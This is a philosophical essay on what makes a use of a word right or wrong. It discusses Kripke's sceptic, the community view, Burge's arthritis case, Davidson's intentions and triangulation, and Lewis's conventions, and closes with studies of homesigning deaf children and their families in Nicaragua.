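Perhaps the missing fact is about what Ruth was disposed to say. She could have been disposed to answer 125 even if nobody ever asked her, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On this view, what she means by "+" is whatever function her answers would follow. Lepore and Ludwig's two gods needed something like this to be true, because they learned each other's meanings from each other's dispositions.

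Kripke's first difficulty is that her dispositions cover only some numbers. Others are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. We can define a function that agrees with addition for all the pairs of numbers she could handle and gives 5 for the rest, and her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. Nobody knows what she would say if she had a much bigger brain and lived long enough, so we can't assume that she would then give the correct sum. Kripke suggests that she might go insane. Adding the condition that she would be carrying out her intention to *add* the numbers assumes what needed explaining.

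Her mistakes are a bigger problem for the view that she means whatever function her answers follow. Suppose she is disposed to say that 6 + 5 is 10, that 6 + 6 is 11 and that 6 + 7 is 12. We want to say that she means addition and gets these sums wrong. But on this view she means some other function, and her answers are correct.

A defender can point out that Ruth has other dispositions, such as a disposition to withdraw her "10" when she counts the marbles. This helps with ordinary slips. But a person may be just as ready to let a confident friend talk her out of a right answer as out of a wrong one. To read Ruth's meaning from her corrections, we have to know which of them are improvements, and that already relies on a difference between right and wrong answers.

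Kripke thought that nearly all the objections came down to a more general one, that a disposition concerns what Ruth will or would say, while the sceptic asked what she ought to say. Failing to do what one is disposed to do isn't in itself a mistake, any more than it is a mistake for a fragile glass to survive a fall.

### Jones and Crusoe

Kripke's own solution accepts that there is no such fact about Ruth, or about anyone. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, and how saying so is useful to them. They are entitled to say that Jones means addition if, in enough cases, his answers agree with those they are inclined to give themselves. The use is easy to see in a shop. A customer asks for five red apples, and the grocer counts aloud to five, handing over an apple at each number. If the grocer started giving bizarre answers, his customers would stop saying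 that he meant five by "five" and stop trusting him to give the right change.

None of this works for a man who has lived alone since birth. Kripke's Robinson Crusoe has a word "green", and one day he confidently applies it to a blue shell. Nobody is there to disagree, so whatever seems right to him is right, and Wittgenstein thought that in such a case we can't talk about "right" at all. Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, draws a similar lesson from Wittgenstein, that nobody can use a private ceremony to set a standard that makes all her later uses of a word right or wrong whatever she thinks of them. If Crusoe had neighbours, they could tell him that the shell isn't green, however sure he was.

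Philosophers call this the community view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes it as making language "not merely potentially but actually social". But Kripke treats it as a brute fact that people agree as they do, not as the missing fact that makes Jones mean addition. He thinks any attempt to explain meaning by this agreement would bring back the sceptic's challenge.

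As Wright (1984) observes, Kripke's interpretation requires that the community not share the solitary speaker's predicament. Simon Blackburn argued that it does, because a community's dispositions are also finite, so all its members might be following a function that differs from addition at very large numbers. Whatever seems right to the community is also right for it, as is the case for Crusoe alone.

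Suppose everyone in a town calls a blue car green one evening because the street lamps are yellow. Nobody corrects anybody, yet they are all wrong, as they discover in the morning. Kripke can say that the morning's agreement entitles them to take back what they said. But Crusoe can also look at his shell again in better light. Blackburn thought Crusoe could interact with his own past in this way, through the signs and symbols he had used earlier. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a book against Kripke's reading, likewise held that a practice requires many occasions but can belong to one person.

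Kripke's defenders can still say that Crusoe has only his own judgement to check himself against. That is a disadvantage, because neighbours could have corrected him on the spot. But a community is in the same position when it checks its own earlier judgement, so Kripke has not shown that only a community can make mistakes.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge, whose example of an isolated society challenged Lewis's definition, gave the community a larger role. In "Individualism and the Mental" (1979), he argued that other people help to determine what a speaker means, including the part he misunderstands.

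His example is a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a fair amount about it. In the passage an MIT course handout quotes, the man correctly thinks that the arthritis in his wrists and fingers hurts more than the arthritis in his ankles, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. Then he tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man drops the idea and, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* recounts, asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

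Burge next imagines the same man, with the same body and aches, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There he could say "I have arthritis in my thigh" and be right. Since the man himself hasn't changed, Burge concludes that the difference in what he means and thinks must come from the people around him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls this position anti-individualism.

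Unlike Kripke, Burge thinks there is a fact about what the patient means, though it lies partly outside the patient. Burge also doesn't base the standard on what most people are inclined to say, so the doctor would be right even if everyone else in the waiting room believed that people could have arthritis in the thigh. Staudacher (2010), in *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*, allows for this kind of inequality between speakers. He argues that conventions alone can't explain why public words mean what they do, and that we also need social norms, under which some people have more power than others.

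Much depends on how readily Burge's patient accepts correction. In *Individualism and Interpretation*, Jackman considers a man who calls stools "chairs", keeps doing so after people tell him it isn't standard, and warns newcomers about his habit. It would be perverse to say that he has false beliefs about chairs, since he just means something different by the word. Burge's patient, by contrast, wants to talk about the disease that doctors treat. This suggests that the medical standard applies to him because he accepts it. Jackman thinks we mostly intend others to interpret us as they would interpret anyone else.

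McKinsey argues in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that Burge's argument doesn't come close to showing what its proponents claim it does. One may also doubt whether the man's mistake is about a word. He might know which disease doctors call arthritis but have a false theory about where it can spread. His error would then be about the disease, and would give no special support to the claim that the community's definition fixes what he means.

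### Is it a mistake to talk differently?

Davidson once held something close to the community view. In lectures from 1970, unpublished for fifty years, he thought that speakers know the conventions of their language and that these conventions settle when a sentence is true. Ludwig points out that this is close to Wittgenstein's view, since a speaker can think he is following the conventions when he isn't. By the time of "The Second Person", Davidson no longer believed that a speaker has to go on using words as others would.

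One of his objections is that agreement with a majority doesn't explain correctness. If Ruth's inclination to say 125 doesn't make it the right answer, it is hard to see how a thousand other people with the same inclination could. Their agreement is good evidence of what she means, because she probably learned the word from people like them. But agreement can be good evidence of something without determining it, as when many clocks show the same time.

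This doesn't settle the matter alone, because general agreement does make the difference for some things. A banknote has its value because people accept it. Davidson therefore also needs to show that meaning isn't like money, and he argues that speaking as others do is not what makes speech meaningful. Ruth understands Kurt's German without ever speaking it. If Kurt were the last living speaker of German, his words would still mean what they do, and Ruth could still find out what they meant. A defender of the community will answer that Kurt learned those words from other Germans, and the earlier worry remains that he and Ruth soon have their own conventions about them. Still, the example shows that Kurt can be understood without Ruth talking as he does, and only being understood seems necessary for him to tell her anything.

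Ludwig notes that this puts Davidson at odds with Wittgenstein, who thought it impossible for someone to follow a rule on only one occasion. Davidson can accept that a speaker might use a word correctly just once, as Donnellan might have done with "glory".

Davidson's remaining objection is that departing from common usage is at most a social fault. Someone who says "precede" for "proceed" may embarrass herself or fail an examination, so she has good reason to learn the usual word, just as she has good reason to learn which fork to use. But if her hearers understand her as she intended, she has still meant something. Simpson notes that people tend to judge bad usage in an almost moral tone, and that this is baseless on Davidson's view. The errors that remain are failures to make oneself understood, which resemble failures in other practical matters.

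Lassiter (2008), in *Externalism, Variation, and Accommodation*, objects that people are sometimes just wrong, and that they often admit it when someone corrects them. Davidson could reply that they are conceding a point of etiquette. That fits "precede", but it doesn't fit Burge's patient. If the patient had learned only a point of etiquette, he would have said that he still had what *he* called arthritis. Instead, he asked what was wrong with his leg. He had been relying on the doctors' standard and was wrong by it. So the comparison with table manners works only for speakers who aren't relying on other people's usage as their standard.

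### Mistakes and new uses

Defenders of the community view also reply that a use can deviate only if there is a standard use to deviate from, an argument Simpson traces to Wittgenstein and Dummett. Without a standard use, there would be no difference between making a mistake and doing something new.

Suppose Ruth and Kurt have lived for months with no other German speaker nearby. One morning it is snowing, and Kurt says "Es regnet" ("It's raining"). Ruth looks out of the window and correctly takes him to mean that it is snowing. He may have picked the wrong word because he was half asleep, or he may have started using "regnet" for anything that falls from the sky. Any other German speaker could say that he had used the wrong word. But if the only standard is how the two of them understand his words that morning, he hasn't made a mistake in either case.

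The sceptic can resist the obvious answer, that Kurt departed from his own earlier practice, by describing that practice so that this morning's remark fits it. Perhaps his practice was always to use "Es regnet" for rain until this morning and for rain or snow from then on. For Simpson, the problem is to explain how speakers who each go their own way can have an actual regularity and not merely a seeming one. In "The Second Person", Davidson himself asks whether, without a social practice for comparison, anything a speaker says will accord with some language or other. If it does, every error becomes a new use, so nobody can misapply a word and words mean nothing.

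A community would protect Kurt from this problem but would face the same problem itself. English speakers once used "deer" for animals in general and gradually came to use it for one kind. No larger group of English speakers existed to tell them they were wrong, and we say that the word's meaning changed. So the defence gives a good reason to think that a speaker needs some standard besides her own opinion, but a weaker reason to think that only a community can provide one.

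Davidson accepts that there has to be a standard for right and wrong use. In "First Person Authority", he says that a speaker can be wrong about what his own words mean, because their meaning depends partly on the clues he has given his hearer. An account of meaning that does without the community has to explain how a speaker can use a word in a way that seems right to her but is wrong, even if she never finds out. Asking her again won't explain this, and neither will asking a second person if whatever seems right to that person is simply counted as right.

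## Can two people's expectations of each other settle right and wrong use?

In a passage of "The Second Person" that Ludwig quotes, Davidson says that the speaker's intention to be interpreted in a certain way provides the "norm" for right and wrong use. She makes a mistake if she speaks in a way that doesn't let her hearer interpret her as she intends, so two people are enough for this norm.

### What a speaker intends

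When Kurt says "Es regnet" to Ruth, he intends her to take his words to mean that it is raining. On Davidson's view, he can intend this without conscious reasoning or any special feeling.

Kurt can't intend his words to mean anything he likes, any more than Humpty Dumpty could. He has to believe that Ruth may understand them as he wants her to, and his intention is reasonable only if he has grounds for that belief. He might have grounds if he has said "Es regnet" in front of her before and seen her reach for an umbrella, or if rain is coming through the roof as he speaks.

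Ruth expects Kurt to say "Es regnet" when he thinks it is raining, and to mean by it what he meant last week. Kurt knows roughly what she expects and chooses his words accordingly. If his words lead her to an interpretation he didn't intend, he has failed at what he was trying to do.

Ruth's expectations alone don't set the standard. Donnellan made no mistake with "glory", although his readers didn't expect him to use it as he did. A speaker who goes against a hearer's expectation makes a mistake only if doing so also defeats his own intention, as it usually does when he gives no hint that he is departing from his usual practice.

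This also explains why people mostly talk as their neighbours do. Someone who wants strangers to understand her has good reason to use words as they would, so she normally intends to. If she accidentally uses a word differently and they misunderstand her, she has gone wrong by her own standard. Burge's patient went wrong even though his doctor understood him. He had also intended to use "arthritis" as doctors do, and that intention made what he said false.

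### A week of "gavagai"

Suppose Ruth goes to stay with the man in Quine's story who said "Gavagai" when a rabbit ran past. Call him Bem. Ruth knows none of his language, and on the first day she guesses that the word means rabbit. Over the next few days Bem says it whenever a rabbit appears and shakes his head when she tries it on a squirrel. She starts fetching a net when she hears the word, and he sees her do it. By the end of the week he has good reason to expect her to take "gavagai" to mean a rabbit, and she has good reason to expect him to use it that way. The table shows four things that could happen next.

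| What Bem does | What he intends Ruth to understand | What she understands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At dusk, says "gavagai" and points at a clump of grass | There is a rabbit | There is a rabbit | A false statement, but no misuse of the word |
| Sees a hedgehog, reaches for his word for hedgehogs and says "gavagai" | There is a hedgehog | There is a rabbit | A misuse |
| Makes Ruth's fur hat hop along the ground and says "gavagai" | He is calling the hat a "gavagai" | He is calling the hat a "gavagai" | A new use |
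| Sees smoke and says "gavagai", having privately decided that the word now means fire | There is a fire | There is a rabbit | A failed attempt at a new use |

Bem's mistake about the grass is like Kurt's mistake about the neighbour's hose. Bem is wrong about what is in front of him, but he uses the word in its usual sense and Ruth understands him. With the hedgehog, he is right about the animal but says the wrong word. This is a misuse even if the hedgehog disappears before Ruth can look and neither of them finds out, because he still didn't say what he intended to.

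When Bem uses "gavagai" for the hat, he deliberately departs from Ruth's expectations but gives her enough clues to follow him. If he says it the next morning while looking for something to put on his head, she'll know what he wants, and the word will have a second meaning for them.

Bem also intends something new when he sees the smoke, but this time Ruth has no way to work out what he means. Ludwig considers a speaker who isn't trying to use her words as before, although her audience thinks she is. If she makes no slip, he says, we can call her use incorrect only in the sense that she gave her audience too little information to interpret it. Bem made this kind of mistake if he thought Ruth might understand him. If he knew she couldn't, then, like Humpty Dumpty, he can't have intended her to.

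A hare is a harder case. Suppose Bem looks at one and says "gavagai". He may have mistaken it for a rabbit or said the wrong word. He may always have used "gavagai" for hares too, though none had come by while Ruth was there, or he may be extending the word to hares for the first time. Ruth hears the same sound in all four cases. If Bem looks again and shakes his head, he is probably taking back a mistake, and if he repeats the word, he probably isn't. She can also wait for the next hare. These observations give her evidence, but on Davidson's account, which case it is depends on what Bem had meant by the word before and whether he intended to go on using it in the same way. Davidson says that intention seems to have "just the properties needed" to make sense of a speaker's failing to go on as before.

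The sceptic who asked whether Ruth meant plus or quus can also ask what makes it true that Bem intended to use "gavagai" for rabbits, and not for rabbits until Sunday and for rabbits or hares from then on. Ludwig points out that Davidson's answer relies on intentions that already settle what would satisfy them. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads Davidson as treating intention as an irreducible state. On this reading, to intend to do something is to judge without qualification that doing it is desirable. If so, Davidson doesn't have to explain Bem's intention in terms of simpler facts. But Kripke called the same reply desperate when it was made about meaning, and it isn't obviously better for intention.

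### Surprises and mistakes

Expectations can seem unable to make the use of a word right or wrong. A farmer who expects rain and gets sunshine is surprised, and the sunshine may be unwelcome to him, but it isn't a mistake. Ruth's expectation that Bem will say "gavagai" for rabbits is likewise a prediction. If he says it for a hedgehog, her prediction is false, but it doesn't follow that he has used the word wrongly.

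This objection rests on a distinction that Bilgrami (2017) draws in *Norm and Failure in Mind and Meaning* between failing to meet a norm and ceasing to do what one tends to do. We speak of heart failure and engine failure, but a heart that stops has only ceased to do what hearts tend to do. We may criticise someone for neglecting the heart, but only because we value something else, such as life. Bilgrami reserves the word "norm" for standards that people can be criticised for failing to meet, and he doesn't think any tendency can supply one.

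Davidson can accept all this, because on his account the speaker's intention sets the standard. Bilgrami gives the example of a man who intends to take an umbrella to work. If he leaves without it, he has failed by his own standard, whatever anyone predicted. Bilgrami thinks the intention is itself a norm, because forming it is enough to make some later actions count as keeping to it and others as falling short.

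A person can have such a commitment and repeatedly fail to act on it, so Bilgrami distinguishes her from someone who never had it by how she is disposed to react to her failures. She is liable to feel guilty, criticise herself and try to do better. Bem shows a mild form of this reaction when he hears himself say "gavagai" for a hedgehog. He is annoyed with himself and corrects the word, whereas Ruth is only surprised.

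Bilgrami also describes someone who, in a moment of distraction, agrees to the opposite of what she believes. She should take back what she said, because it never expressed what she thought. If inconsistency were her only fault, she could correct it equally well by giving up the belief. Bem should take back "gavagai" for the same reason. He could also remove the mismatch by deciding that the word now applies to hedgehogs, but that would start a new use, and his remark would still have been a slip.

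This defence may need a different view of intention from Davidson's own. According to Bilgrami, Davidson regarded beliefs, desires and intentions as causal dispositions that, unlike the fragility of glass, are subject to principles of rationality such as consistency. If intentions are only dispositions, Davidson faces Kripke's objection that failing to do what one is disposed to do isn't in itself a mistake. Davidson's account of error therefore seems to work better with the view Bilgrami finds in Wittgenstein, that beliefs, desires and intentions are themselves norms.

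### Does meaning need norms of its own?

Bem's intentions give him standards to live up to, but that doesn't show that the meaning of "gavagai" gives him additional ones. Kripke thought meaning did bring its own standard, because the sceptic wanted to know what Ruth ought to answer if she means plus. Davidson denied that meaning is normative in this way, although he thought norms were essential to the mind. Bilgrami finds this combination surprising, because speaking is something that people with minds do. He says Davidson never explained it, but he still thinks Davidson was right. Another philosopher, Engel, reports that Davidson also firmly rejected the idea that truth is a norm for belief.

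Bilgrami holds that a norm exists only where someone could fail to meet it. Bem can fail to say the word he wanted, and he can fail to make Ruth understand. It is harder to see how he could say "gavagai", intend it to mean that there is a fire, believe that Ruth may take it that way, and still fail to mean that. If he can't fail at that, then by Bilgrami's test meaning has no norm of its own, and Bem's failures are all failures at other things he was trying to do. But if the clues a speaker has given help fix what his words mean, as Davidson thought, Bem may have failed to make "gavagai" mean fire.

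The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss also deny that meaning is normative, focusing on the word "correct". If "green" means green, people apply it correctly only to green things. Glüer and Wikforss argue that this only separates the things the word is true of from the things it isn't, and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. Similarly, an egg has to reach a certain weight to count as large, but it doesn't follow that eggs ought to be large.

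Someone who calls a blue shell green usually had reason not to, but that reason comes from her aim of saying something true or from what she owes to people who were relying on her. A liar who calls the shell green may be doing wrong, yet he is using the word in its ordinary sense and as he planned. Ludwig reads Wikforss as thinking that even Wittgenstein wasn't committed to the view that meaning something involves following rules. Ludwig finds this hard to reconcile with what Wittgenstein wrote.

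If Glüer and Wikforss are right, Ruth and Bem's expectations don't have to create an obligation to call rabbits "gavagai". But something must still make the word true of rabbits and false of hedgehogs, or Bem couldn't use it to say anything false, by mistake or on purpose.

### Finding the rabbit

When a rabbit makes Bem say "gavagai", the rabbit is only one of many causes of his remark. Others include the light that travels from the rabbit to his eyes, the pattern it forms on his retinas, and the meeting of the rabbit's parents. Because the remark has so many causes, causation alone doesn't settle what it is about.

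Davidson's solution is triangulation, in which two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions. In the example that Ludwig quotes, a child learning to say "table" reacts in similar ways to different tables. The adults watching find the tables similar, and the child's reactions to them similar too. Davidson imagines one line from the child towards whatever prompts the child's response, another from the adults towards whatever prompts theirs, and a third between the child and the adults. The first two lines meet at the table, which everyone in the room can react to, unlike the pattern on the child's retinas.

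Ruth and Bem do the same with the rabbit. Each looks at the rabbit and at the other person, and notices what the other does. The rabbit in the grass is the common cause of their reactions, so "gavagai" is about the rabbit.

Triangulation also lets each of them check their own reactions against the other's. Once each expects the other to react to rabbits, if only one of them does, somebody may be wrong. For example, Bem sees a rabbit at dusk, while Ruth, who is standing nearer, sees only grass. Davidson thought that such exchanges give people the idea of a truth independent of their own opinions.

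Davidson thinks that without a second creature, there is no fact about whether the first is responding to things at a distance or to what happens on its skin, so nobody can speak a language without having interacted with someone else. In a footnote that Ludwig mentions, Davidson seems to allow that past interaction is enough. If so, Defoe's Robinson Crusoe, who grew up in York, could still mean things by his words after the shipwreck, but Kripke's Crusoe, alone since birth, could not. Davidson and the defenders of the community view agree that someone who had always been alone couldn't misuse a word, but Davidson thinks that misuse requires only one other person, who needn't use the same words.

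Triangulation is better at showing how far away the object is than at showing which of its features matters. The rabbit is also an animal, a furry thing and a possible meal. Davidson answers that the relevant feature is the one both people find similar from case to case. Ruth and Bem may find all furry animals similar, as well as all rabbits, and then they need further cases, such as the squirrel, to work out which group the word applies to. They also have to sort things in much the same way to begin with. Sugden made the same point about precedents, and Davidson accepts it, saying that nobody can be a speaker unless there are others enough like her.

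### Wrong together

Suppose someone has put a stuffed rabbit near the warren. Bem says "gavagai", Ruth fetches the net, and they creep up on it. Neither person's expectations have failed, and Ruth has understood Bem exactly as he intended. If a use were correct whenever it fitted both people's expectations, they would be right to call the stuffed rabbit "gavagai". They would be no better off than a Crusoe who has only his own opinion to go by.

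Davidson can reject this, because on his account what the word is true of depends on what has regularly caused their reactions, not on their agreement on one occasion. Until now, live rabbits have caused those reactions, so both people are wrong about the stuffed one, even if they never find out that it is stuffed.

But they couldn't be wrong every time. If every "rabbit" Ruth and Bem had ever seen had been stuffed, the common cause of their reactions would have been stuffed rabbits, and an interpreter should take "gavagai" to apply to those. Davidson accepts this consequence, which follows from his view that a speaker must be largely right about her surroundings.

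Slow changes cause more difficulty. Suppose that over several years Ruth and Bem both begin to call hares "gavagai", a word they used to keep for rabbits, and neither notices the change. Judged by their intention to go on as before, both are using the word wrongly, but judged by their intention to be understood, both are using it correctly. Davidson relies on both intentions to explain error, and here they give opposite results. If the question is whether Ruth and Bem are communicating, the intention to be understood matters more, and we would probably say that the word has changed its meaning, as "deer" did.

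### A circle?

Triangulation may also seem to presuppose thought, which it is meant to explain. Armstrong notes that a simple form is common in nature, as when a school of fish turns away from a shark or two monkeys struggle over an egg that has fallen from a nest. These animals react to something in their surroundings and to each other, but that isn't yet enough to give them a distinction between truth and error. Davidson is mostly interested in a richer form, as when friends play poker or a student asks her professor what "recursion" means. These people understand one another well enough to talk about mistakes, but they already have thoughts and a language.

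According to Armstrong, Davidson replies that thought and language may emerge together, with neither more basic than the other. He never promised to explain either one in terms that involve neither. Ludwig still sees a difficulty, because finding one thing similar to another means thinking of both in a certain way, for example as rabbits. If Ruth has to find Bem's reactions similar before they can triangulate, triangulation can't explain how anyone comes to think of things in a certain way at all. This seems right, and it suggests that Davidson has described a condition thinkers must meet without explaining how a creature could come to meet it.

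Armstrong agrees with critics who say that Davidson neglected creatures that are more than simple organisms but don't yet have concepts of truth and error, such as young children. In an experiment by the psychologist Dare Baldwin, an adult looked at one toy and named it while the child was looking at another. By about eighteen months, children tended to connect the word with the toy that the adult was looking at. They could follow another person's attention to an object when they had only a few words of their own.

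The circle matters less for the question of right and wrong use, because Ruth and Bem can both think before they meet. They need to give one new word a use that can be right or wrong, and they can rely on each other's thoughts to do it.

### What the speaker knows

Smith objects that Davidson leaves out the speaker's point of view. Triangulation is supposed to make two people speakers, but Davidson never says how they use their situation to mean anything. Smith points out that Wittgenstein at least worried about how a person knows what a rule requires of her. A theorist who considers only behaviour might also interpret someone's words in a reasonable way that conflicts with her own understanding of them.

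Smith accepts that a speaker can mean by her words only what other people could know she means. But he denies that her meaning must therefore lie in her observable behaviour. Her behaviour can show others that she understands a word, he says, without being what her understanding consists in.

Davidson had an explanation of why speakers usually know what they mean. To understand Bem, Ruth has to make an inference that would be difficult if someone spelled it out, whereas Bem doesn't have to infer anything. Neither of them knows what Bem's words mean in a special or mysterious way. This explains why Bem is in a better position than Ruth to know what his words mean, but it explains little about how his grasp of "gavagai" leads him to say it when he sees a rabbit.

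Smith's objection is stronger against triangulation than against the rest of Davidson's account. Bem's own intention sets the standard for his words, and he couldn't fall short of it unless he had some idea of what he was trying to get across. So Davidson already gives the speaker's point of view an important place, even if he doesn't describe it in detail.

Smith repairs triangulation by adding experience to it. He begins with Davidson's observation that a teacher may think she is passing on a word's existing meaning, while for the learner the sound is only now acquiring one. Suppose a mother and her child are both looking at a dog, each aware of the other's attention. The mother says "dog", and the child attaches the sound to what they are looking at together. The child has no reason to distinguish what the word means to her from what it means to anybody else. When her uncle says "dog",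 she hears it with that meaning.

Smith compares this with seeing someone suddenly turn his head. To find out what he saw, I look where he is looking and assume that he sees what I see. The child makes the same kind of assumption about words. She can't first collect evidence for it, because she would have to rely on it to understand anyone who gave her evidence. Smith thinks she is entitled to it from the start. The assumption is also fairly safe, as long as she stays among people who talk like those she learned from.

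If Smith is right, most of what hearers expect of speakers initially comes from the hearers' own understanding of the words, rather than from predictions based on observing the speakers. Ruth's week with Bem is then unusual, because she has no understanding of "gavagai" to start from. Smith allows that people in her position have to interpret more deliberately, or triangulate with the speaker when they have very little other evidence.

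### Why "goed" sounds wrong

Armstrong thinks that some judgements about language can't be explained by what two people do on one occasion. English speakers readily accept new verbs in sentences about a student who tried to "whiskey" the punch at a reception or a delivery boy who "porched" the newspaper, but many reject "She was able to airplane to Australia" and "I goed for a run". The usual explanation is that "fly" and "went" already have these meanings and block the new words.

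This explanation depends on how people have used words in the past. Davidson requires only that speaker and hearer arrive at the same interpretation on a given occasion, so Armstrong says Davidson can't explain why "porched" is acceptable and "goed" isn't. Davidson could add that past use limits which new uses a hearer will accept, but Armstrong thinks this would make Davidson's account a version of the conventionalism that Davidson rejected.

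Davidson could reply that "goed" is intelligible, since children often say it and their parents know what they mean. The speaker makes herself understood, so by Davidson's standard she hasn't made a mistake about meaning, even if "goed" is wrong in some other way. He could add that "goed" sounds odd to a hearer because her prior theory already includes "went".

The reply protects Davidson's account of meaning, but it means accepting part of Armstrong's point. People do judge that "goed" is wrong, and Davidson can't explain why without mentioning past use. The speaker's own past use isn't enough, because "goed" sounds just as odd from an adult stranger whose habits the hearer knows nothing about. The judgement seems to rest on how English speakers in general have talked.

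Other judgements don't seem to depend on history or on anyone's expectations. In one of Smith's examples, "Mary expects to feed herself", the word "herself" refers to Mary. In "I wonder who Mary expects to feed herself", it doesn't, and English speakers never think it does, although few could say why. Smith attributes this to the structure the human mind gives sentences. Armstrong accepts that some judgements have this kind of source.

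### What Lewis adds

Lewis also explains language by what people expect of each other, but in a convention people have preferences as well as expectations. In *Convention*, he argued that someone who breaks a convention usually acts against her own preferences and those of people who reasonably relied on her, so others have grounds to criticise her. This is his own answer to the objection that an expectation only predicts what someone will do. Bem's slip about the hedgehog disappoints Ruth as well as surprising her, because they both wanted her to understand.

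For Lewis, the two people's expectations must also sustain a regularity. When Bem first calls Ruth's hat a "gavagai", he can't be relying on a convention, and none will form later if neither of them expects to use the word that way again. For Davidson, Bem's single remark already has a meaning, and Bem could already have got it wrong, for instance by picking up a glove in the dark and thinking it was the hat.

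Lewis also sets a stricter requirement than Davidson on what people must know. In Bennett's "connive" example, the man and his hearer have no convention in Lewis's sense, but Davidson requires only that she understood him as he intended.

Armstrong adds that Lewis's coordination problems arise only where people's interests largely agree, whereas triangulation doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The monkeys fighting over the egg react to it and to each other, although each wants the other to lose. To find out how much agreement communication requires, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Manolo Martínez used a computer to search hundreds of thousands of signalling games in which the sender's and receiver's preferences overlapped to different degrees. They looked for games with a stable way of using signals, where neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Some games had one even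 when the players' preferences didn't overlap at all, and games with stable signalling became steadily more common as the overlap increased.

Armstrong concludes that a theory of language needs both conventions and triangulation, a position he calls moderate conventionalism. Conventions explain a great deal about how people talk, but communication is possible without the common interests and common knowledge that Lewis required. This position fits the evidence better than Lewis's view or Davidson's alone. Signals can work between players who have no common interests, and "goed" sounds wrong because of what English speakers already say.

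Armstrong also doubts that simple learning models can replace people's expectations of each other. Learners like Skyrms's urns need a great many rounds to settle on a code, whereas people often agree on a new word after one encounter. The modeller also tells the learners whether each round has succeeded, while people have to work this out from signs such as a furrowed brow or a break in eye contact. When Ruth went to get the net, Bem could tell that she had understood "gavagai", but only because he had some idea of what someone expecting a rabbit would do.

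## What happens when people must communicate with no code agreed in advance?

Ruth, Kurt and Bem are invented, so philosophers who argue about them have to guess how well they would communicate. Some real people have been in a similar position. Most deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and a few of these children grow up without learning one. They can't hear speech and nobody signs to them, so they communicate with their families through gestures they develop themselves, which researchers call homesign.

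In *Language from the Ground Up*, the philosopher Endre Begby (2017) uses homesign to challenge the idea that language is a finished structure passed from one generation to the next. He argues that deaf children can build core properties of language, including meaning, for themselves, each in their own way. If gestures could get their meaning only from conventions learned from a community, most of a homesigner's gestures would mean nothing.

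Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, draws on the psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow's observations to describe how homesigners make themselves understood. They catch the other person's eye and make sure they are both looking at the same thing. If the other person doesn't seem to follow, they repeat or change the gesture. They tend to reuse a small stock of gestures, which are easier to recognise than a new picture drawn in the air each time.

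Begby concludes that homesigners' communication depends on their skill in using the situation and judging what the other person needs, because they have so few conventions. This fits Davidson's account of how a hearer arrives at a passing theory. But the small stock of gestures also fits Lewis's account of convention, since someone who reuses a gesture because it worked before has begun to follow a precedent. To find out whether homesigners and their families end up with conventions, we need to know how much the families understand.

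### Twenty years in the same house

Carrigan and Coppola (2017) tested the families of four deaf homesigners in Nicaragua in *Successful communication does not drive language development*. The homesigners had never met one another, so each had developed a separate gesture system. Each homesigner watched short films of simple events, such as a man kissing a woman or a sheet of paper burning, and described them in gestures. Their mothers later watched recordings and chose the matching picture from a set of four.

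One mother chose the right picture 75 per cent of the time, and the other three between 46 and 53 per cent. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Each mother had lived with her deaf child for at least twenty years. The mothers did better when one of their hearing children described the same events in Spanish, although for one mother the difference could have been due to chance.

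Carrigan and Coppola also tested six siblings and one father, who scored between 56 and 72 per cent. Relatives who were younger when they began communicating with the homesigner tended to understand more, but the number of years they had spent together made no clear difference.

Carrigan and Coppola showed the recordings to four deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the homesigners. Each scored higher than the mother who had watched the same recordings, and in three of the four pairs the difference was too large to put down to chance. This suggests that the gestures themselves were not the main problem. However, the strangers had used a visual language since early childhood and averaged 15 years of education, compared with about two for the mothers. Carrigan and Coppola suggest that the mothers may have had trouble processing the gestures quickly enough.

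When a film showed one person doing something to another, the mothers' most common mistake was to choose the picture in which the two people had swapped roles. Earlier research had found that these homesigners order their gestures systematically, but the mothers don't seem to have used that order to work out who was doing what. One mother had a regular order in her own gestures, but it differed from her son's.

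This is hard to reconcile with Lewis's account. A homesigner's gesture order is regular, and another order would have served as well, but his mother doesn't understand it in the way he uses it, so they have no convention about it. This also weakens Abreu's suggestion that a speaker's consistency is best explained by his hope that his hearer will come to understand him. A homesigner may well hope for this, but he has kept the same order despite having little success in twenty years. Carrigan and Coppola conclude that successful communication is not the main source of homesign's structure. Some of that structure probably comes from the way people's minds organise what they want to express, as Smith suggested about "herself".

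Davidson's position also faces some difficulty. He held that a speaker can mean something by her words only if she has reason to think her hearer will understand. This makes it unclear whether a homesigner means anything by the order of his signs when his mother misses it. He may reasonably think he does. At home she usually knows who was in the room and what happened yesterday, so she can often work out who kissed whom without noticing the order, and he has no indication that she missed it.

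Carrigan and Coppola removed context from their test to measure how well the mothers understood the gestures alone. Outside the test, homesigners joke with their families, discuss politics and describe their dreams. The contrast shows how much two people can communicate with a poor shared code if they also share a home and a history. It lends less support to the claim that people could share a whole language without conventions, since many of the relatives could not reliably follow a description of a man kissing a woman without context.

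The families have some gestures to start from, because hearing people gesture as they talk and a deaf child sees them do it. The mothers also used some of the same gestures as their deaf children, so each family probably has a few conventions.

### What a homesigner knows about other minds

Davidson needed the premise that only a creature with a language can have beliefs about what others believe. Deaf children who learn a language late seem to offer a test of it. The usual experiment is like the one in which infants watched a woman reach for a toy, except that the experimenter asks the child where a doll will look. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported in 1995 that 65 per cent of deaf children aged 8 to 13 from hearing families failed such a test, which hearing children usually pass at four or five.

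This seems to support Davidson, but Begby doubts that the children have trouble understanding other minds. He points out that the results vary a good deal between studies. In a 2006 study by Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl, 91 per cent of a group aged 8 to 24 passed. But the group had learned to sign relatively early, so the two results may be compatible.

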